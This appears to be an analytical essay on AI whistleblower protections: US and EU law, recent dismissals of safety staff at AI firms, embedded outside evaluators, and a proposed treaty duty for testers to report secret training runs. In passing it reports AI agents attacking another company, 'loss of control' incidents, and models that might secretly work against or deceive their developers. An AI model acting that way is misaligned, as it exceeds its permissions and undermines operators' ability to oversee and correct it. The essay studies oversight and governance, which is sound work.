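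In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and would have at least six years to file a complaint.

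The table compares how the bill and California's laws would treat four people who discover a serious danger at a large AI developer. The middle columns assume the danger is large enough to count as catastrophic.

| Person | Does California protect a report that the developer broke the law? | Does California protect a warning about a lawful danger? | Would the federal bill protect a warning about the danger? |
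|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester on the staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salesman on the staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contractor | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | No | No |

The bill is more complicated than the last column shows, because a danger counts only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblowing law has this condition. The tester would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could use even a superficial response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the condition.

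They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As drafted, it would not protect someone who reported a violation of SB 53 that broke no federal law and posed no substantial danger, so that person would have to rely on California law. They propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, or 500 times California's fine.

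The bill's exclusion of outside evaluators is harder to defend. An evaluator may find that a developer reported only its favourable test results. The wrongdoer is then the developer, not her employer, so if the developer cuts off her access to its models, that does not count as retaliation against an employee. Unpaid testers have the same problem. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) objects that the public's safety should not depend on whether a laboratory pays the person who tests its model.

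Congress has been slow to act. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

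By the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, and much of their attention had moved to chip export controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If neither bill passes with these protections before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses.

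### Protection in the European Union

The EU relies on a general law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which covers people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors, volunteers and board members. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks this protection would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

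The directive's preamble extends protection to people who are legally required to report to an authority as part of their job. An outside evaluator would probably have a stronger claim under the directive than under California law, because she would not have to be an employee of the company she reports.

Under its original timetable, the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models for the European Commission, has opened its own channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, describe it as the world's first to specialise in AI. Under the directive, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and generally give feedback within three months. As in California, the AI Act requires the company, not the individual tester, to report serious incidents.

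These protections would be much weaker for someone in a secret government programme. The directive does not override national rules on classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

Several recent disputes show why the wording of these laws matters. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

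In June, a former engineer sued xAI in a California court, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). If safety was not among his responsibilities, SB 53 would not protect his warnings about dangers that break no law. The Act does not count bias as a catastrophic risk, so he would need another law to protect his warnings about it.

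The closest test of duty speech, meaning speech that is part of an employee's job, came around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. Korbak's work included talking to METR, because he was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR" (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

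OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it. Balesni denied sharing company secrets. The public statements do not establish who is right. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepted that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself fully, but thought its record justified suspicion.

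Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not help him. He was probably a covered employee, but METR is a private organisation, and the Act protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. He would have had a much stronger claim if he had taken the same information to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to think it showed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. OpenAI has promised to give outside evaluators more access, so more of its staff will need to talk to them. In their letter to the company, the three researchers asked it to state clearly how employees may do so.

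## A treaty duty for AI safety staff with no internal channel

The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed could argue with the company in public and could have reported to California's Attorney General. A tester on a secret government project would have neither option.

Suppose two rival powers have signed a treaty that bans very large training runs, and one of them is secretly carrying out such a run at a military site. A tester there must check whether the new model can plan cyberattacks. Her manager, the minister who approved the project and the officials who fund it all know that it breaks the treaty. If she complains to any of them, they will learn nothing new except that she is a risk. Only the treaty body, which is abroad, might act on her report. Under the treaty, her country promised to require AI safety staff to report breaches to that body.

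A private company could also hide a project, but the tester's government might then help her. A project run by the state is a much harder case for a duty to report.

### What treaty proposals offer insiders

People who design AI treaties have thought mostly about protecting insiders and hardly at all about obliging them to report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

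The draft gives insiders a right to report and strong protection if they do, but its article on whistleblowers does not oblige anyone to come forward. The protection covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a breach, including employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives whom the report puts at risk. Governments would have to prevent their dismissal, prosecution or imprisonment, and non-disclosure agreements could not stop them from reporting. The treaty body would accept anonymous reports, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

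This protection would be weakest if the United States or China were the one cheating. The treaty body would have to pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities separately, but if only ten testers worked on a project, the details of a report might identify its author. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would also need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. A government with a covert programme could therefore read the report about it and block the inspection. Other countries could still respond with sanctions or more drastic measures.

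Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) came closer to proposing a duty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they mention that a treaty might oblige staff to tell inspectors the truth in interviews. This duty would cover only answers to questions, so a tester whom nobody interviewed could keep quiet without breaking it. Harack and colleagues also doubt that it would be enough, because a state could keep people who knew about a breach away from interviewers or make sure they were loyal.

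The same report describes a more elaborate arrangement. A state would guarantee that certain people knew about the relevant work, and each of them would regularly travel to a neutral place where they could speak safely. Because everyone would make the trip, going would not identify anyone as an informer. To protect military secrets, each person might answer only yes or no, and the organisers would add up the answers before releasing them.

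A state could defeat even this arrangement by hiding the project from the people who travelled, choosing them for their loyalty, or threatening their families. Harack and colleagues concluded that whistleblower schemes could help verify compliance in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They listed whistleblower programmes, which would protect and encourage people who report, as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance. The other five were staff interviews, intelligence work and three methods of monitoring chips. Whistleblower programmes could start soon because they need no new technology, but how well they worked would depend on "the number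 and loyalty of accomplices".

The two groups disagree partly because they had different kinds of project in mind. Baker and colleagues were concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would be difficult to staff entirely with loyal people. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to developing the most advanced models. But a state could probably find a few people it trusted, and Scher and colleagues also noted that a secret effort to find a new method of building AI might need only a few researchers.

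Other proposals also rely on protecting and encouraging whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as a way for employees to vouch credibly for their employers' claims. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends rewards, protection and anonymity for whistleblowers, and advice for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

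Governments might resist a duty even more than rewards, because a duty would require a government to order its citizens to inform on it. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their draft, noting that other countries' payments to whistleblowers could look like paying citizens to betray their own country.

### Obliging every citizen to report

Societal verification, an older idea in arms control, goes further and would oblige every citizen to report a breach. Its great advantage is that a government cannot keep all its citizens away from a secret project. Workers have to pour the concrete, connect the power supply and deliver the chips, and any of them might become suspicious.

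One objection is that when millions of people share a duty to report, each can assume that somebody else will do it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Most citizens could not tell a banned data centre from a legal one, so the treaty body might receive thousands of mistaken reports. An unscrupulous government could also use the duty as an excuse to make neighbours spy on each other.

The duty would also expose an open society's breaches more often than a dictatorship's, because people who trust their courts and newspapers are more likely to report their own government. A democracy might refuse to sign a treaty that exposed its own cheating but not its rival's.

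Scher and colleagues say the international system of nuclear inspections encourages insiders to report, but does not protect them if their own government retaliates and national law does not help. Without such protection, a general duty to report would expose ordinary people to great risk for a treaty that most of them had never read.

Limiting the duty to AI safety staff would solve some of these problems, because the staff would be few enough to train and would understand more of what they saw. But a government could keep a few hundred testers away from a project much more easily than it could keep away everyone who built the site.

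### Outside evaluators in AI companies

A tester might find it easier to report to an outsider who already worked in her building. AI companies have begun to admit such outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Later that month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

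Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators see less and need the company's approval to publish.

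OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of OpenAI's choice of organisations but thought their access fell short of what it had promised in September.

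The restrictions on talking to staff would matter most to an employee with a secret to report. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may reveal the refusal.

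An honest company may need rules like these to protect its secrets. But if the managers were running a covert programme, a tester who approached an evaluator would alert the people she wanted to report. Some staff may already be wary. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed his account.

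Evaluators answer to the public through their reports, but they also depend on companies for access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to do evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that the evaluations might achieve little if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

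Governments have stronger powers over private developers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's Attorney General said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No outside authority could easily sue a state's secret laboratory.

The embedded auditors in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be more independent, because the United States and China would supply them. An American auditor in a Chinese laboratory would not depend on that laboratory for her job. But a Chinese tester who confided in her would be talking to a representative of a rival government, and prosecutors might call that espionage. Secret sites would also have no auditors, because auditors would work only in organisations the treaty body knew about.

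### From noticing the programme to reporting it

A duty to report is useless if the tester never learns of the programme. Her managers can divide the work so that she sees a model but not where it came from, or do without testers.

If she does learn of the project, she still has to recognise that it breaks the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' limits, a run of 10²³ operations would be legal if the treaty body had approved it, and she would probably have no way to check whether it had. She might also know how the model behaves but not how much computing went into it. Her manager could tell her that the project is exempt, and she might well believe him, since a treaty could at first exempt some sites or types of work from scrutiny, as Harack and colleagues suggest.

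She then needs a safe way to reach the treaty body. The body can publish its address, but a secret site may ban personal phones, monitor its computers and restrict travel. Training would help if she received it while working at a declared laboratory, because she would take the knowledge with her to the secret site.

A safety employee's own government would be very unlikely to punish her for keeping its secret, so any penalty for silence would have to come from abroad. The treaty body could not imprison her. Other countries might refuse visas to people who had knowingly stayed silent, but that would seem minor to someone facing decades in prison for speaking.

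Conscience might matter more. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases, and found that at least 87 per cent apparently acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Half made their first report to an outside party.

These cases show why some people spoke but not how many others stayed silent, because the lists consisted of famous whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. Most of them were in the United States, where the press and courts are relatively free. At least two-thirds reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast enough for a fraud that continues for years but perhaps too slow for a training run that lasts a few months.

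### An example with ten testers

Suppose ten testers could work on the covert project. The table gives invented probabilities that a tester completes each step, given that they have completed the steps above it. The probability of reporting reflects any punishment for silence and the much larger punishment for revealing secrets.

| Step | No duty | Duty | Duty, with testers kept off the project |
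|---|---|---|---|
| She learns of the programme | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| She recognises a breach | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| She knows how to reach the treaty body | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| She decides to report | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Her report gets out before anyone stops her | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **A given tester reports successfully** | 0.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| **At least one of the ten does** | 8% | 29% | 2% |

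Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives p, the chance that a given tester reports successfully. If the testers act independently, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The duty raises that chance from 8 to 29 per cent, but much of the gain comes from the training and published address that accompany it. A treaty could provide both without requiring anyone to report, and the chance would then be 20 per cent. The other nine percentage points come from assuming that a duty makes a tester somewhat more willing to report.

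The tester's decision whether to report limits the chance of a successful report more than anything else. If every tester who knew how to report decided to do so, that chance would rise from 29 to 92 per cent. It would rise only to 50 per cent if every report got out, and only to 39 per cent if testers recognised every breach. An offer of asylum that doubled the share of testers willing to report, from 15 to 30 per cent, would also raise it to 50 per cent.

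If the state responds to the duty by keeping testers off the project, the chance falls to 2 per cent, lower than with no duty. With these figures, the duty does more good than harm only if each tester still has at least a 19 per cent chance of learning about the programme.

The testers also may not act independently. If the state has screened all ten for loyalty, their decisions will probably be similar. In the extreme case where all ten make the same decision, the chance of a report under the duty is 3.4 per cent, the same as with one tester, instead of 29 per cent.

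Giving engineers the duty as well would make it much harder for the state to exclude everyone who has it, because the state can do without testers but can't train a model without engineers. If 100 engineers worked on the project and each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of reporting successfully, the chance that at least one did so would be 18 per cent. Extending the duty would also bring back the volunteer's dilemma, since each engineer could leave the reporting to someone else.

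### When secrecy law forbids the report

A country that adopted the duty would also have to change its secrecy law. Otherwise the tester could break the law whether she spoke or stayed silent.

The exception for reports to the treaty body would have to be explicit. Scher and colleagues' draft tells governments not to prosecute whistleblowers, but each country would still have to write that protection into its own law. The draft also restricts the sharing of dangerous AI research, and its commentary cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and punished unauthorised disclosure with fines and prison. A country that adopted similar secrecy rules for AI would need to make clear that a tester could attach technical evidence to her report.

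Governments would probably accept only a narrow exception. It might let a staff member tell the treaty body that a run exists, where it is and roughly how large it is, but forbid her to send the model or its code, or reveal its military purpose. That would limit the damage to national security while still giving inspectors a location to visit. But the government could more easily dismiss such a short report as a mistake or a lie.

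A legal exception would not stop a determined government from detaining her or charging her with something else, so she might have to leave the country. Scher and colleagues point out that refugee law protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and that countries might have to amend it to ensure AI whistleblowers qualify. The number of people admitted should not be an obstacle, since a 1949 American law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

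A treaty duty might strengthen her claim to asylum, because she could argue that her country was prosecuting her for something it had promised to make her do. But she would still have to leave the country, and a government that suspected her could take her passport or stop her children from leaving.

### Signing a regular declaration

If testers have only a duty to report, the treaty body can't tell whether a silent tester has seen nothing or is withholding something. The treaty could also require every tester to sign a monthly statement to the treaty body that she had not worked on an undeclared training run above the limit and did not know of one. A tester on a covert project would then have to lie or leave the form unsigned, and a missing signature would be a warning even if she revealed no secrets.

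Some internet companies use a similar method. They regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government orders, and they stop publishing it if they receive one.

Harack and colleagues argue that declarations also make breaches easier to discover, because an inspector only has to find a discrepancy with what a state has declared. A colleague's photograph could prove a signed statement false, as it could an entry in a ship's oil record book.

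Suppose a laboratory has 50 testers, and in any month 2 per cent of them fail to sign because they are ill, have resigned or have forgotten. On average, one signature will be missing each month. If the state moves ten testers to a covert project and three of them refuse to lie, about four will be missing. Innocent causes would produce four or more missing signatures in fewer than 2 per cent of months, or about once every five years, so the treaty body would have good reason to ask for interviews.

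Across 20 laboratories of this size, however, such a coincidence would happen about once every three months. The treaty body would have to treat missing signatures as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a breach.

The tester's manager could also stand over her while she signed. Because everyone can see who has not signed, the state would know whom to threaten, whereas it might not notice someone who reports in secret. Signing in private at a neutral place abroad would reduce the pressure on her, but not the danger to her family at home.

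Punishing people for failing to sign would also be a mistake, even though a missing signature is much easier to prove than a guilty silence. A penalty would encourage a tester who would rather not lie to sign anyway, and the treaty body would lose the warning that a missing signature gives.

The state might leave its secret staff off the list of people who must sign. The treaty body could make this harder by listing everyone who had worked in the field before the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft already provides for monitoring where researchers with experience of restricted work are employed, and a list of several thousand people would be manageable. A tester who disappeared from her old job would then have to explain where she had gone. The state could still recruit recent graduates unknown to the treaty body, but they would have less experience.

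Declarations would probably work better than a duty to report for people who are unwilling to lie but too frightened to contact a foreign inspectorate. They would do little for people the state had already persuaded or terrified into lying.

### Whether to impose the duty

The duty's supporters can fairly say that it removes doubt about who should report. It also gives the tester an excuse, because she can tell her family and colleagues that the law required her to report. Treviño and Victor's mixed results are a reason not to expect too much from this excuse, and colleagues on a military project may be less forgiving than the restaurant workers in that study.

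The duty could also deter governments from cheating. A minister planning a covert programme would have to assume that any tester might report it, and he would need time to find people he trusted. If he could not find enough, he might delay or abandon the project. Harack and colleagues' doubts about secret government projects suggest that many governments would find enough trusted people, although the researchers did not estimate how often.

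Opponents can reply that the duty would mark out the people the state most needed to control. The state could screen testers for loyalty before hiring them, or convince them it would identify anyone who reported. Even at declared laboratories, managers might start leaving testers out of meetings, as executives have done to internal auditors. The testers would then be less able to find ordinary safety problems, which would do harm even if nobody ever broke the treaty.

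A treaty duty to report could also make a banned, covert programme more dangerous. A state that feared testers' reports might keep them off the programme and train a powerful model without anyone qualified to check whether it would deceive its operators or escape their control. The duty would then not have made the programme any easier to detect.

A treaty duty to report would also be unfair to a tester whose own government would imprison her for speaking. Threatening her with punishment from both sides would be cruel and ineffective. A treaty could instead give everyone who works on AI a protected right to report, and impose a duty only on testers who can report without breaking their country's secrecy law. The duty would then apply to testers at a company hiding a project from a government that wanted to comply, but testers in a secret state laboratory would have only the right.

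All of these measures depend on covert programmes needing people. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to develop its models significantly faster. If AI systems take over more of this work, a government will need fewer engineers and testers for a secret project and can more easily choose only people who would never report it.
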